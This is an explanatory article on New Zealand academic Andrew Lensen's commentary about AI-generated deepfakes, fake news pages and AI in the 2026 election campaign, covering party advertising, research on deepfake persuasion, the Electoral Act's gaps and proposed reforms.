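# Andrew Lensen on deepfakes, misinformation and AI in New Zealand elections

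## Who Andrew Lensen is and how AI entered New Zealand campaigns

Andrew Lensen is a New Zealand computer scientist who often comments in the country's media on artificial intelligence (AI), including AI-generated fake images, video and audio. He is a senior lecturer in AI and directs the AI programme at Victoria University of Wellington. Since 2023 he has argued that the country's politicians are too slow to regulate AI, and in 2026, an election year, he turned to its use in campaigns.

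He earned all his degrees at the same university, finishing a doctorate in computer science in 2019, and became a lecturer there in 2020 and a senior lecturer in January 2023. He mainly researches explainable AI (systems whose workings people can inspect) and the social and ethical effects of AI in New Zealand. His methods include genetic programming, which evolves computer programs through a process modelled on natural selection, and dimensionality reduction, which compresses data with many variables into a few. He has collaborated on uses of AI in ecology, flood modelling and legal decision-making. His university profile does not list image forensics or electoral law among his specialisms. When he tells a reporter that a picture is plainly AI-made, he speaks as a well-informed computer scientist, and he has worked with co-authors who know the details of the law.

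In January 2025 Lensen also became a director of LensenMcGavin AI, a consultancy in "responsible AI" that he helped to launch. *AI is already creeping into election campaigns. NZ's rules aren't ready* (Lensen and Geddis, 2026) calls for new election rules. In it, Lensen disclosed the consultancy and funding from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, a government department. His co-author, the law professor Andrew Geddis, had nothing to disclose. The consultancy would probably gain customers if Parliament passed the AI laws Lensen asks for. The ministry funding, if anything, gives him a reason to go easier on the government, which he often criticises.

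That criticism won him one of two Critic and Conscience of Society awards in March 2026. The Gama Foundation, a philanthropic trust, sponsors the award for academics who comment on public issues. In Universities New Zealand's announcement, *Debating the future of AI and entrepreneurship* (2026), Lensen complained that public talk about AI swings between a hype bubble and a dystopia. He said he tries to bring nuance and to "hold big tech and the government accountable" for harm.

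### The terms, from one Facebook page

In early 2026 a Facebook page called NZ News Hub was taking stories from real New Zealand newsrooms and attaching AI-made pictures and video to them. It had no connection with Newshub, a news organisation that closed in 2024. Dirga (2026) found in *NZ 'media outlet' misrepresents news with AI images and video* that whoever ran the page had animated a press photograph of the finance minister, Nicola Willis, so that she seemed to speak words that did not match the real footage of the event. The clip is a deepfake, an AI-generated or AI-altered image, video or audio recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. NSW Parliament's *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* defines the term in nearly the same way.

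A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a real person. It can provide the audio for a video like the one of Willis or be used on its own. The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, pointed out in May 2023 that a campaign could clone a candidate's voice and use it to hold phone conversations with voters.

AI slop is low-quality AI-made material published in bulk, usually to attract clicks and reactions. NZ News Hub published dozens of such posts a week, according to RNZ's *How fake NZ news pages are swamping Facebook with AI slop* (2026), and many of them were not deepfakes. For example, one illustrated a story about the kererū, the native wood pigeon, with a bird that looks nothing like a kererū, but it was not a deepfake because it didn't misrepresent a person.

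Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the motive, and it becomes disinformation when somebody spreads it to deceive. The person who turned the Willis photograph into a video presumably knew it wasn't a recording, so passing it off as news was disinformation. A follower who believed the clip and shared it was spreading misinformation. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because it depends on intent. Lensen thought such pages were run to gain engagement, followers and perhaps advertising revenue, in which case the deception is a way to make money and may have no political purpose.

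### What he wrote alone, what he signed with others

Lensen (2023) wrote his main solo piece, *Why ignoring the threat of AI puts everyone at risk*, during the 2023 election campaign, criticising the parties for saying so little about AI. By 2025 he had co-written an open letter, with more than 500 signatories, calling for a bipartisan effort to regulate AI according to risk and for a national oversight body. He discussed it in The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* (2025). Most of his comments on fakes and elections came in a burst in early 2026.

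| Date | Item | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Lensen on the parties' silence about AI | Written alone |
| By November 2025 | Open letter on AI regulation | Written jointly |
| 4 November 2025 | The Spinoff on politicians' own use of AI | Quotations in a news story |
| January 2026 | Article with the legal scholar Cassandra Mudgway on sexualised deepfakes | Written jointly |
| 5 February 2026 | Dirga on the NZ News Hub page | Quotations in a news story |
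| 9 February 2026 | RNZ on fake news pages | Quotations in a news story, some repeated from 5 February |
| March 2026 | Lensen and Geddis on AI in election campaigns | Written jointly |
| 26 March 2026 | Universities New Zealand on his award | Quotations in a press release |

The column on the right matters most for legal claims. Lensen and Geddis don't indicate who wrote which part of their article, but the point that the ban on "undue influence" over voters dates from the 19th century and has not been used for many years presumably comes from Geddis, who teaches law at the University of Otago. Attributing it to Lensen alone would credit a computer scientist with legal authority he doesn't have and leave out the lawyer who has it. The same applies to legal claims in the article with Mudgway. The proposals can fairly be attributed to Lensen because he signed them.

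Lensen has also discussed the law on his own, more broadly. In an interview with The Spinoff that was not about elections, he said that the Bill of Rights forbids ethnic discrimination, but AI models may have learned from biased data. He also said that the right to information about official decisions means less if an AI system made the decision and nobody can explain how. He wanted Parliament to update the laws behind both rights, along with fair trading and copyright law, and he admired the European Union's principle of regulating riskier uses more strictly. He feared that New Zealand would act only after a terrible case, such as mass fraud or child sexual abuse.

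### The October 2023 article

Lensen published his solo article in the last days of the 2023 campaign. He wrote that AI was "an elephant in the room" and that there had been "barely a peep" about it from those seeking election. When he checked the parties' documents, he found that Labour mentioned AI twice in its 74-page manifesto and promised a "just transition" for affected workers without describing one. In its technology policy, National promised a "minister of technology" who would ensure the safe and ethical use of AI, but didn't explain what that meant or how anyone would enforce it. The Greens had general principles for digital technology but nothing specific to AI, and he could find no technology policy on the other parties' websites.

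Lensen was also unhappy with the party leaders. In a televised debate, a moderator had asked whether AI was a threat to humanity. Labour's Chris Hipkins, then prime minister, answered "potentially", and National's Christopher Luxon saw good and bad parts. The leaders also discussed a tax on AI to support workers who lose their jobs to it. Hipkins was unsure how it would work, and Luxon thought it was a long way off. Lensen flatly disagreed with Luxon. He cited 4,000 American jobs lost to AI in May 2023 and a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI would force 12 million American workers to switch jobs by 2030. The first figure does little to support his case, since 4,000 jobs is a tiny number in the American labour market, and the second is a forecast about the United States rather than New Zealand.

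The passage on misinformation is closest to his later work. He argued that social media had fed misinformation, disinformation and political polarisation for two decades, and that new, more human-like bots (software that carries out repetitive tasks automatically) would make these threats more pervasive and harder to combat. He also warned that without active regulation, New Zealand's people and political system could be open to manipulation by "malign foreign interests". In 2023 he supported neither warning with a New Zealand case, and he did not explain how such manipulation would work.

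Much of the article was about other concerns, including his worry that AI in health, government and employment would entrench existing prejudice. He wrote that models trained on Western data contain no knowledge of tikanga (Māori customary practice), and that defaulting to English puts smaller languages at risk. The public service was already using AI to schedule hospital beds and to help decide whether to release prisoners. New Zealand's lawmakers had fallen behind those in the European Union, Canada and several American states. He cited an Ipsos survey in which 63 percent of New Zealanders were nervous about AI and only 35 percent understood where organisations were using it.

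His demands were as broad as his worries. He wanted:

- privacy law that treats data as a taonga (treasure) and requires informed consent before anyone trains AI on it
- "well-resourced, specialised policing" to investigate deepfakes used for identity theft and revenge porn
- rules on what the state may automate, with benefit eligibility and low-level sentencing as his examples
- investment in the workforce and in Māori-driven AI research, and some way to keep the profits from local data in the country.

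That list does not include election advertising. Deepfakes come up once, as a matter for the police. Lensen did not mention National's AI-made attack advertisements, although they had been national news less than five months earlier and he named Midjourney, the image generator behind some of them. He did not cite the advertisements as a precedent until March 2026, when writing with Geddis.

### "Fake nurses" and the stock photo defence

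The advertisements came to light on 23 May 2023, when Newshub showed Luxon, then leader of the opposition, some of his party's social media posts. NZ Herald's *National Party uses AI in attack ads* (2023) quotes him denying that National was using AI, or at least "not that I'm aware of". A party spokesperson then confirmed that it was. Newshub's *National uses realistic-looking AI-generated health workers, scared woman to front attack ads* describes invented nurses, robbers and a victim of crime, as well as an imitation of the cast of the *Fast and Furious* films. The nurses smiled beside a health recruitment policy. 1News' *National's AI-made ads are no big deal* (2023) describes masked figures ransacking a shop above a line attacking the Labour government's record on crime.

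By the next day Luxon was defending National's use of AI, and he made the same argument on several programmes. In Newshub's *National leader Christopher Luxon defends party using artificial intelligence* (2023), he said he saw no difference between buying a stock photograph of an actor playing a nurse and making the picture with AI. He told RNZ that the choice was up to his social media team and that he had no issue with it (*Chris Luxon defends National's use of AI*, 2023).

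This is a decent argument in the case of the nurses. Nobody assumes that the smiling nurse in a party leaflet is a particular nurse who supports the party, and neither a staged photograph of a robbery nor a generated one records a real crime. The television host Laura Tupou, in a report by Newshub (2023), still objected to the party inventing Māori and Pasifika people for attack advertisements, though most of the Aucklanders a breakfast programme stopped in the street were fairly relaxed. But the argument covers only images of invented people. The AI commentator Paul Duignan saw this limit at once and asked "Can you generate stills of the other party?" in 1News' *Revealed*.

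The same investigation found a Midjourney account that had produced two of the published images and several dozen that were apparently never used, including one from the prompt "Scared woman clutching her purse at night." The account's name was changed within 24 hours of a request for comment, and National refused to disclose its prompts for the images of the nurses and the robbers.

Scammers made the known deepfakes of New Zealand politicians in these years. AAP reported in *Audio of NZ PM's speeches manipulated* that a Facebook page doctored footage of Luxon in September 2023 to promote a trading platform. The following year, somebody made a deepfake of the Labour politician Ayesha Verrall selling a blood pressure treatment, which Williams (2024) exposed in *Deepfake of NZ politician Ayesha Verrall used in scam ads*.

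### From invented people to opponents

Duignan had given Luxon some credit in 2023 for saying that he would not use AI to make videos, but by November 2025 his party, National, had posted one. In it, a figure in the party's colours switches off a teenager's PlayStation and the teenager decides to get a job. A cartoon character with a Labour logo sits beside the teenager. The Spinoff also listed an AI-generated "happy Māori couple" from ACT, a libertarian party in the governing coalition, and a "Temu Hipkins" post by Winston Peters, who leads New Zealand First, which is also in the coalition.

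National then targeted its opponents directly, posting AI-generated images on Facebook at 5.34 pm on Monday 9 February 2026, according to a member of the public in *Official Information Act request relating to AI images* (2026), a reply published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC). The caption, which another requester copied out in DPMC's *Official Information Act request relating to AI image guidelines and use* (2026), began with "LEAKED!" and presented the images as what AI "knows" about Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori (an indigenous rights party), namely more taxing, more spending and more borrowing. A third requester, in DPMC's *Official Information Act request relating to the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), called the images caricatures of the three parties' members.

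Caricatures of this kind are not deepfakes in any useful sense, because a cartoon does not pass for a record of something its subject did, and this one was captioned as AI-drawn. The target had changed since 2023 to the leader of the opposition, and the stock photo defence no longer applied because picture libraries do not sell photos of actors playing that role. The requesters wanted the prompts, the approval process and the party's AI policy. The department refused all three requests, saying that it held none of this material and that political parties are not subject to the Official Information Act. Voters who want to know how a party made an advertisement therefore depend on the party's willingness to tell them.

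### What the parties promised

The day after National's post, 1News' *What parties say about the threat of AI to fool voters* (2026) set out the positions of all six parties in Parliament. Each rejected the use of AI to mislead voters, but they differed over what they would make with AI themselves.

Labour said it did not generate images or video with AI, and that other parties should disclose any they used. It had said much the same about its own material in 2023. The Greens, whose co-leaders had signed Lensen's open letter, planned no generative AI in their campaign materials, but admitted they could not keep every AI tool out of the campaign. ACT's position had changed most since 2023, when it had not used AI imagery and was not considering it. It now used AI for drafting, research and some pictures, with staff checking the results, and ruled out false images of real people only "as a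 rule". New Zealand First would use AI for memes and images, with a label, but not for scripts or strategy. Its campaign manager worried less about rival parties than about what anyone with an AI tool could post on social media. Te Pāti Māori accepted AI as part of politics if parties disclosed it and respected tikanga, and said its MPs were constantly the subjects of fake AI images meant to stir up anti-Māori feeling.

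National said it sometimes used AI-generated content on social media, would "strive" to mark it, and did not condone depicting real people in misleading ways. Its caricatures from the day before were consistent with that because of the caption, so the promise still left a lot of room for attacks on opponents.

Parties across Parliament therefore supported some form of disclosure nine months before the vote. But their statements were all voluntary and the conditions varied, with ACT expecting disclosure only where material could mislead. No party told 1News that it wanted a law. The election on 7 November 2026 produced a hung parliament. *Deadlocked final result in New Zealand's election* (Graham-McLay, 2026) reports a final count of 65 of 130 seats for the National-led coalition, 58 for the opposition bloc and seven for the centrist newcomer Opportunity.

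## AI in election campaigns: the harm to voters and the rules he wants

Lensen wanted a law, and in March 2026, a month after the parties made their voluntary promises, he and Geddis argued that New Zealand's election rules were out of date and proposed two changes. They worried about AI in campaigns for four reasons: smears now cost almost nothing to make, lobby groups and foreign actors can make them too, fake images sway even people who know they are fake, and AI can tailor messages to each voter. Their article gives each reason only a few sentences, so most of the evidence for and against comes from other people.

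### Why they think voters are at risk

The point about cost is the easiest to accept. Attack advertisements are centuries old, but a smear campaign once needed a professional illustrator, and now almost anyone can produce one. The AI attacks cited as examples came from National, which could presumably have paid an illustrator anyway, so free tools matter more to people who had no budget before.

Lensen and Geddis also warn about people outside the parties. They say lobby groups can "do the dirty work" for a party that keeps its distance, and foreign actors could swing a close election. Lensen had raised the foreign threat on his own in 2023. Their joint article mentions fake news sites that posted videos of politicians, but it doesn't name a lobby group or foreign government that has interfered in this way in New Zealand. It also says a candidate could profile voters and automatically write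 to each about their biggest concern, but it cites no evidence that such tailored messages win more votes than ordinary ones.

The claim about known fakes is the most surprising, because it would mean that exposing a fake does not stop it from influencing people. They write that research suggests people who see an AI-generated image are more likely to think somebody guilty of a crime, even if they know the image is fake. They are probably referring to *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), which came out two months earlier and fits the description, except that the participants watched videos.

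### An experiment with fake confessions

Clark and Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The second is the most useful here because it compared different warnings. Americans watched a one-minute clip, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official called John Carter admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face. A control group saw a version with the confession drowned out by a slot machine. Before the clip, some participants read a warning that deepfakes exist, some read that this video was a deepfake, and some read no warning.

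The table gives the share of each group who judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real confession | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

In the control group the figure was 10.4 percent, so the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the other half, because 44.7 percent of the 47 people who had read either warning and agreed that the clip was fake still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third experiment, British participants watched a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The result was similar, with 87.5 percent believing the confession without a warning and 56 percent with one.

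One reason to be careful with these numbers is that the groups in the second experiment had only 34 to 48 people each. Clark and Lewandowsky also concede that the set-up may have confused participants, who had to judge Carter, an invented man, from a video that was fake even within his story. Some may have taken the confession as part of the plot. They also knew almost nothing else about Carter, whereas New Zealand voters have known Chris Hipkins for years, so one clip would presumably influence them less.

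Other experiments had broadly similar results, but their findings differ on how well corrections work. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) describes homemade deepfakes that planted false memories of political scandals and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20 percent. Plain text often worked just as well, and a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effect after the researchers told them the truth. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study in which fact-checks did not undo all the damage. Researchers at NSW Parliament cite an earlier experiment in which fact-checks by journalists greatly reduced or even removed the damage.

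The first of the two changes Lensen and Geddis propose is a rule that election advertisements must disclose the use of AI, so that voters can make an informed decision. But they have just cited research in which people who were told a video was fake went on believing it, and they don't address the tension. I still think the rule is worthwhile if labels are easy to add, since halving the effect of a smear would help, but the wording matters a lot. If a video were labelled only "Made with AI", viewers would not know from the label that the candidate never said those words. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings altogether because they add to distrust of real videos.

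### The case that the danger is overstated

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted. They think a shortage of false material never limited misinformation, because the internet already has far more of it than anyone will look at. Voters have limited attention, and a fake has no effect unless somebody sees it. The people who consume the most misinformation seek it out because it suits what they already believe.

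In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay also doubt that realism makes much difference. Someone who wants to mislead voters can take an old photograph out of context or slow down a video, and these crude methods still work. They argue that people care more about the source, so a poor smartphone video shared by the BBC would have much more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user.

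They dispute the concern about tailored messages by citing experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, in which GPT-4 wrote persuasive political messages but targeting them at individuals made no measurable difference. This is better evidence than Lensen and Geddis offer, but it is becoming outdated. The experiments used single written messages from GPT-4, a 2023 model, while current models are far more capable and can argue back and forth with a voter.

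The wider evidence on election results also partly supports the sceptics. NSW Parliament reports that researchers have found no clear effect of deepfakes on votes, and cites a study of 11 countries in which no deepfake was decisive. But such an effect would be very hard to detect, because voters often can't say what changed their minds and 100 votes might be enough to decide a marginal seat. The 11-country study also found signs that trust in information and politics was weakening.

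The two sides disagree less than it seems. Clark and Lewandowsky counted only people who could answer a question about the video's content, so everyone in their results had paid attention to it. In a campaign, most people never see a given fake, so it can harm those who watch it without changing the election result. If Simon and Altay are right about sources, voters should worry most about fakes from accounts they already follow, including those of the parties, which are the easiest publishers to regulate.

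### Two fakes from the 2026 campaign

In August 2026, a Facebook page with a Turkish name, Pozitif Yolculuk, was posting false stories about Chris Hipkins every day. Its managers were in Vietnam and Canada, according to *Disinformation operation targets Chris Hipkins ahead of election* (Elmas, 2026). In these stories, he was suing the broadcaster TVNZ for $250 million, he and his fiancée had just had twins, she was seriously ill, and he had died. OpenAI's verification tool showed that several of the pictures were AI-generated.

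Foreigners did use AI to spread lies about a party leader before the election, as Lensen and Geddis had warned. It is much less clear whether they wanted to influence the election. They invented a flattering Netflix series about Labour's leader, which someone trying to defeat the party would be unlikely to do. At least one post led to a spam website, which suggests that the people running the page wanted clicks. Some posts had thousands of views, a modest audience for a national campaign.

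A more obviously political example was a fake Labour poster that showed Hipkins beside the former prime minister Jacinda Ardern and promised to make her governor-general, the monarch's representative in New Zealand. In *No, Labour hasn't promised to make Jacinda Ardern NZ governor-general*, Atkinson reported Labour's denial on 14 October. She traced the picture of the pair to an April post by a clickbait page, The Oceanic Press, and Google's SynthID tool confirmed that Google's AI had made the picture.

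Somebody had turned AI slop into election disinformation, which gives some support to the worry about material that is easy to produce. But the false claim was in the caption, and a real photograph of Hipkins and Ardern would have worked nearly as well, much as Simon and Altay would expect. Neither fact-check measured whether anyone changed their vote.

### What the Electoral Act covers

New Zealand's *Electoral Act 1993*, as it stood on 1 January 2026, sets the rules on campaign material. It defines an election advertisement as an advertisement in any medium that people could reasonably regard as encouraging voters to support or reject a candidate or party, whether or not it names the candidate or party. The definition excludes news organisations' editorial content and personal political views that an individual posts online without payment.

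Every election advertisement must carry a promoter statement, which gives the name and contact details of the person behind it, though an email address is enough for the contact details. An advertisement that encourages people to vote for a candidate or party also needs written permission from that candidate or the party secretary, but an advertisement that attacks them does not need their permission.

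Spending caps apply for up to three months before election day. They cover design and publication costs and the value of donated material, but not volunteers' free labour. Cheap AI weakens these rules because a person who makes a hundred images with a free tool, and posts them without paying Facebook to promote them, uses almost none of the allowance. Overseas people cannot register as promoters, so they must stay within the spending limit for unregistered promoters, but free posts fit easily under that limit too.

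None of these rules requires an advertisement to be true. Advice that Scoop (2005) published before an earlier election described the Act as "generally not concerned with the accuracy" of advertising, so the gap is much older than generative AI. There are two main exceptions.

One rule makes it an offence to publish a statement you know is false in an important respect, in order to influence how somebody votes. "Statement" includes pictures, so a deepfake can qualify. The rule applies only from two days before election day until the polls close, which in 2026 meant 5 to 7 November. On election day itself the Act already bans publishing almost anything likely to influence a vote, true or false, so the offence mainly adds two days of protection. Someone who posted a lie on 4 November and left it online, without drawing attention to it again, would commit no offence.

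The short window made sense when nearly everybody voted on one day. In a letter quoted in *Peters v The Electoral Commission*, the Electoral Commission explained that the offence was a response to lies told on the eve of an election, when rivals had too little time to correct them. Voting now takes place over 12 days, as Lensen and Geddis point out, so people can vote for about nine days before the offence applies.

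The other exception is undue influence, which mainly concerns force and threats but also covers fraud that stops people voting freely. New Zealand's *Corrupt Practices Prevention Act 1881* already banned the use of "any fraudulent device or contrivance" to interfere with someone's vote. Lensen and Geddis write that the modern offence could in theory apply to AI messages that suppress turnout or mislead people about how to vote. Relying on it would be risky because it has gone unused for so long.

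### Four examples

An AI cartoon of an opponent is legal if it has a promoter statement. A caricature isn't normally a statement of fact, so the ban on knowingly publishing false statements is unlikely to apply, even in the last days before the election, unless the cartoonist adds an invented policy or quotation.

The AI stock photo of a nurse is legal on the same terms. If the party gave her a name and a story about why she had left the country, it would be making a false statement, but it would commit an offence only if it published the statement in the final three days.

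A fake speech by a party leader, released on the first day of advance voting, would fall into the most serious gap in the law. The person who made it may have to include a promoter statement, and would break the law by omitting one if it was required. But the lie itself is not an offence under the false-statement rule, even if it influences people who vote that day. A prosecutor could try a charge of undue influence, though the examples that Lensen and Geddis give concern turnout and the voting process, not lies about a candidate.

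A fake notice that polling places have closed probably isn't an election advertisement, because it favours nobody, so it needs no promoter statement. In the last three days of voting, the ban on knowingly false statements could apply. On election day, publishing something likely to make people abstain can also bring a fine of up to $20,000. Earlier in the voting period, undue influence is the best available charge. Ireland had a similar case in 2025, when deepfake news reports announced that the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn and that the election had been cancelled. According to NSW Parliament, some platforms removed the reports after she complained, and she won the election.

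### The two proposals

Besides the disclosure rule, Lensen and Geddis want to extend the ban on deliberate lies to the whole advance voting period. I think this is the stronger proposal because it would make the fake speech an offence from the first day of voting and treat a forged letter or doctored photograph the same way as a deepfake. It would also restore the offence's original purpose, since a correction can't help somebody who has already voted.

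One objection to a longer window is that it would limit free expression. Politicians constantly accuse each other of lying, and they would have more days in which to take disputes about tax or crime figures to the police. Some people would keep quiet to be safe. But the offence requires proof that the publisher *knew* the statement was false, which protects honest mistakes and most exaggeration. New Zealand already accepts this limit on speech for three days, and I don't see why a lie should be more acceptable on the first day of voting than on the last.

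Satire is more of a problem for the disclosure rule, though less than it seems, because a label rarely ruins a cartoon. National had captioned its own caricatures as AI-made, and in Australia, people have defended deepfakes of the politicians Annastacia Palaszczuk and Peter Dutton as satire precisely because they were clearly marked. But labels may do little against this kind of material. In a sample of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 American election, described by NSW Parliament, 78.3 percent relied on things like humour and emotion instead of deception.

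Lensen and Geddis also do not say how much AI a party has to use before it must disclose it. On a broad reading, a party would have to label both the invented nurse and a leaflet that a staff member drafted with a chatbot, and voters would soon stop noticing the labels. A rule limited to realistic pictures, video and audio of real people or events would be easier to follow and would focus on the material most likely to deceive.

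Enforcement is the hardest part. A person who fakes a speech to deceive voters will not label it, so the disclosure rule would mostly bind parties and established lobby groups. If Parliament attached the rule to the existing definition of an election advertisement, it would not cover individuals who post their own views for free. Punishment would also come late. The Electoral Commission passes suspected offences under the advertising rules to the police, and its letter in the *Peters* case, about material from the 2014 campaign, is dated more than six weeks after that election.

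The rules would be harder to enforce against anonymous publishers overseas. A false story about Hipkins having twins doesn't encourage a vote either way, so the disclosure rule would probably not apply to it, and a court would struggle to find an intention to influence votes. The fake Labour poster was closer to an election advertisement, but it was circulating more than three weeks before election day, too early even for the extended ban on lies. The two proposals would therefore have done little about either fake. Lensen and Geddis admit that new rules "will not solve every problem".

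### What other places have done

Lensen and Geddis cite the European Union and the many American states with laws on deepfakes in campaigns as models. The European law resembles their first proposal because it requires people who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. They also mention the Australian Electoral Commission's "disinformation register", which corrects false claims about how voting works. Such a register would help with the notice about closed polling places but not with the fake speech, because it doesn't cover claims about parties or candidates. The University of Waikato's *Playing politics with AI* describes stricter rules in other countries, including a South Korean ban on deepfakes in political advertising for the 90 days before an election and a ban in Singapore on altered material that misrepresents candidates.

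The Australian state of New South Wales introduced its own ban in March 2026, the month Lensen and Geddis published their article. They don't mention it, although it is the more useful comparison. According to NSW Parliament, the ban covers publishing deepfakes during an election period and is the second such reform in Australia, after South Australia's. Making publication an offence suits the fake speech much better than requiring a label. But the ban covers only deepfakes, whereas the extended New Zealand offence would cover lies of every kind.

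The ban also poses a greater risk to free speech. The state's politicians debated whether it was compatible with the freedom of political communication that Australian courts have found in the constitution. New Zealand courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so politicians, who are also the most likely targets of the satire, would have to settle the argument there. The first test in New South Wales will be the 2027 state election.

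New Zealand had made neither change when Lensen and Geddis wrote. Its Parliament had just had a good opportunity when it amended large parts of the Electoral Act in December 2025. It added a definition of the "advance polling period", the phrase a longer ban on lies would need, but left the ban at three days. Lensen had told The Spinoff the month before that many politicians did not understand AI or its risks. Extending the ban required little understanding of either, since the gap between the first vote and the start of the ban would exist without AI.

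## Fake news pages, disaster images and the limits of detection

Most of Lensen's comments on fakes in early 2026 were about news and disasters, not elections. On 22 January a landslide at Mount Maunganui, a seaside town in the North Island, hit a campground and killed six people. AI-generated pictures of it soon appeared on TikTok. RNZ's *Officials' warnings after AI images of Mt Maunganui slip spread online* (2026) describes pictures of brown water rushing down a mountain and ruined tents near undamaged campervans. Lensen believed this was the first time AI images of a New Zealand disaster had circulated online. He wasn't surprised, because people had been making AI images about politics for about a year, and he expected more because they are so easy to make.

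Dirga (2026), in *Facebook pages peddle AI images of NZ landslide disaster*, found similar fakes on Facebook, including a picture of houses buried by the slip, although nobody lives on the mountain. Pages based in Vietnam made up stories that a 15-year-old victim had screamed warnings and recorded a final video. No credible outlet had reported any of this, and the websites linked in the posts had no such video. One post used a real Reuters photograph of a different landslide, so the people behind these pages did not depend on AI.

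### What 1News found on NZ News Hub

NZ News Hub, the page whose operators animated the photograph of Nicola Willis, also covered the landslide. For *AI-generated 'news' pages on social media misleading thousands of Kiwis* (2026), 1News reporters reviewed 209 posts from January and found no AI label on any image. They also identified at least ten pages that worked the same way. NZ News Hub had about 4,700 followers, but individual posts regularly drew more than 1,000 likes and comments.

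The operators turned a still photograph of another 15-year-old victim into a video of her dancing, with acrobatic moves that Dirga called highly unrealistic. They also animated a photograph of parents whose daughter had died by suicide, so that the couple seemed to smile at each other. In other pictures they added crushed houses and cars to the slip, and showed New Zealand police in foreign uniforms with their guns drawn.

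When a commenter objected to an AI photo, the page replied, "The news is true." This was largely true of the text, which came from real reporting, so such pages are harder to dismiss than pure invention. Lensen warned that details may still be wrong because AI systems rewrite the stories.

The page disappeared from Facebook on 9 February, and 1News could not establish whether its operators or Facebook's owner, Meta, had removed it. But four days later, *Fake NZ news page flooding Facebook with AI images* (Dirga, 2026) described a very similar page called NZ Daily Hub. That page was still active in March and had managers in Sri Lanka, according to *AI images distort NZ fatal crashes, emergency incidents* (Lee, 2026). By October another Sri Lankan page was posing as an Australian news site, as Summers reported in *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images*.

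### Why people run these pages

Lensen suggested that the operators of fake news pages used AI images in the hope of engagement and advertising revenue, and to avoid the copyright risk of reposting a newsroom's photographs. He thought some images could be "rage-bait", fakes so obvious that people comment to complain.

Similar pages support the revenue motive. AAP FactCheck's *Warriors fans targeted with AI-generated fake news* describes a page run from Vietnam that published invented stories about a New Zealand rugby league club, each with a link to a website full of adverts. Rage-bait is plausible too, because many comments on NZ News Hub complained about its images. The copyright theory is weaker, because RNZ reported that the operators animated newsrooms' own photographs and reposted large parts of RNZ's articles, which somebody worried about copyright would presumably avoid. Lensen also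 said that some people have "more nefarious reasons". In June, after a spate of fake stories about athletes' families, Bodo Lang, a marketing professor at Massey University, told 1News (2026) that some posters may, for example, want to plant malicious software on readers' computers.

Lensen also said that such pages are "nearly always fully automated". A script monitors real news sites and passes each story to a language model to rewrite, and other software then makes a picture and posts the result. NZ News Hub's operators had left chatbot text in some posts, including an offer to make the story "shorter, more dramatic". So nobody was checking the posts carefully, but the leftover text doesn't prove full automation, because a person copying from a chat window could make the same mistake.

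In November 2026 he made a similar economic argument about a shopping scam. Schulz (2026), in *No, this Otago grandmother is not sewing baskets until her hands hurt*, investigated a YouTube video in which an AI-generated grandmother was selling the last of her handmade washing baskets. They cost $107, but Temu sold the same basket for $21.46. Lensen said it might take a few days to set up a workflow for such clips, and that if 1 percent of people fell for one, it would be "still a good chunk of cash". The video had more than 1.2 million views, so if 1 percent of those had led to a sale, the sellers would have taken about $1.3 million. His 1 percent is only an illustration, but a far lower rate would still pay for a few days' work.

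### Two claims about trust

Lensen argues that fake outlets lower trust in real ones. He imagined readers seeing fakes on social media and asking why they should trust 1News or the *Herald*. The comments on NZ News Hub show some sign of this, with people blaming "the media" for images that no news organisation had anything to do with. 1News also cited a survey in which only 32 percent of New Zealanders trusted the news, but that result was public by June 2025, before NZ News Hub started in late November, so the page cannot have caused it. Nobody seems to have measured whether trust fell among people who saw these pages.

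Lensen also claims that people begin to dismiss real footage as AI. He told RNZ that people overseas were seeing genuine images of the landslide and assuming they were fake. The Spinoff's *No, the fatal Mount Maunganui landslide was not AI* (2026) reports that the BBC posted three genuine clips to its TikTok account, which has 11.1 million followers, on the night of the landslide. Some viewers insisted the clips were AI because a tree moved too smoothly or because bystanders were not running. Witnesses had filmed the footage, and TVNZ staff had assessed it before broadcasting it.

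So Lensen was right that this happens. The Spinoff doesn't say how many viewers were fooled or where they lived. In the comments it describes, New Zealanders soon corrected the error by replying that they had family in the evacuated area, and one person who had declared the video fake apologised. Mistakes about footage from a place with fewer English-speaking locals on TikTok might not be corrected so quickly.

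### Ways to spot a fake

Visible errors are the easiest clue. NZ Daily Hub's pictures included a three-armed cricketer, and NZ News Hub published a police officer with "POPFIL" on his back. In February 2026, Lensen recommended looking for wrong uniforms and garbled text, but only "for now", because he expects these mistakes to disappear. Consumer NZ was still telling people to check the hands in November. In RNZ's *How to tell if an image or video has been created* (2025), Lensen had said that extra fingers basically no longer happen. The grandmother's hands did look wrong, so his claim was slightly premature. A worse problem is that looking for errors also produces false alarms. Viewers called the landslide footage fake because they looked for strange details and found some.

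Local knowledge is often better. When NZ Daily Hub posted an image of a flooded community hall in Oakura, a commenter asked, "Do you really think the locals don't know what the hall looks like?" Lensen made the same point about Mount Maunganui, but noted that people who have never been to New Zealand can't make the comparison. Local knowledge is also little use against a deepfake built on a real photograph, such as the Willis video, because it shows the real room and the real people.

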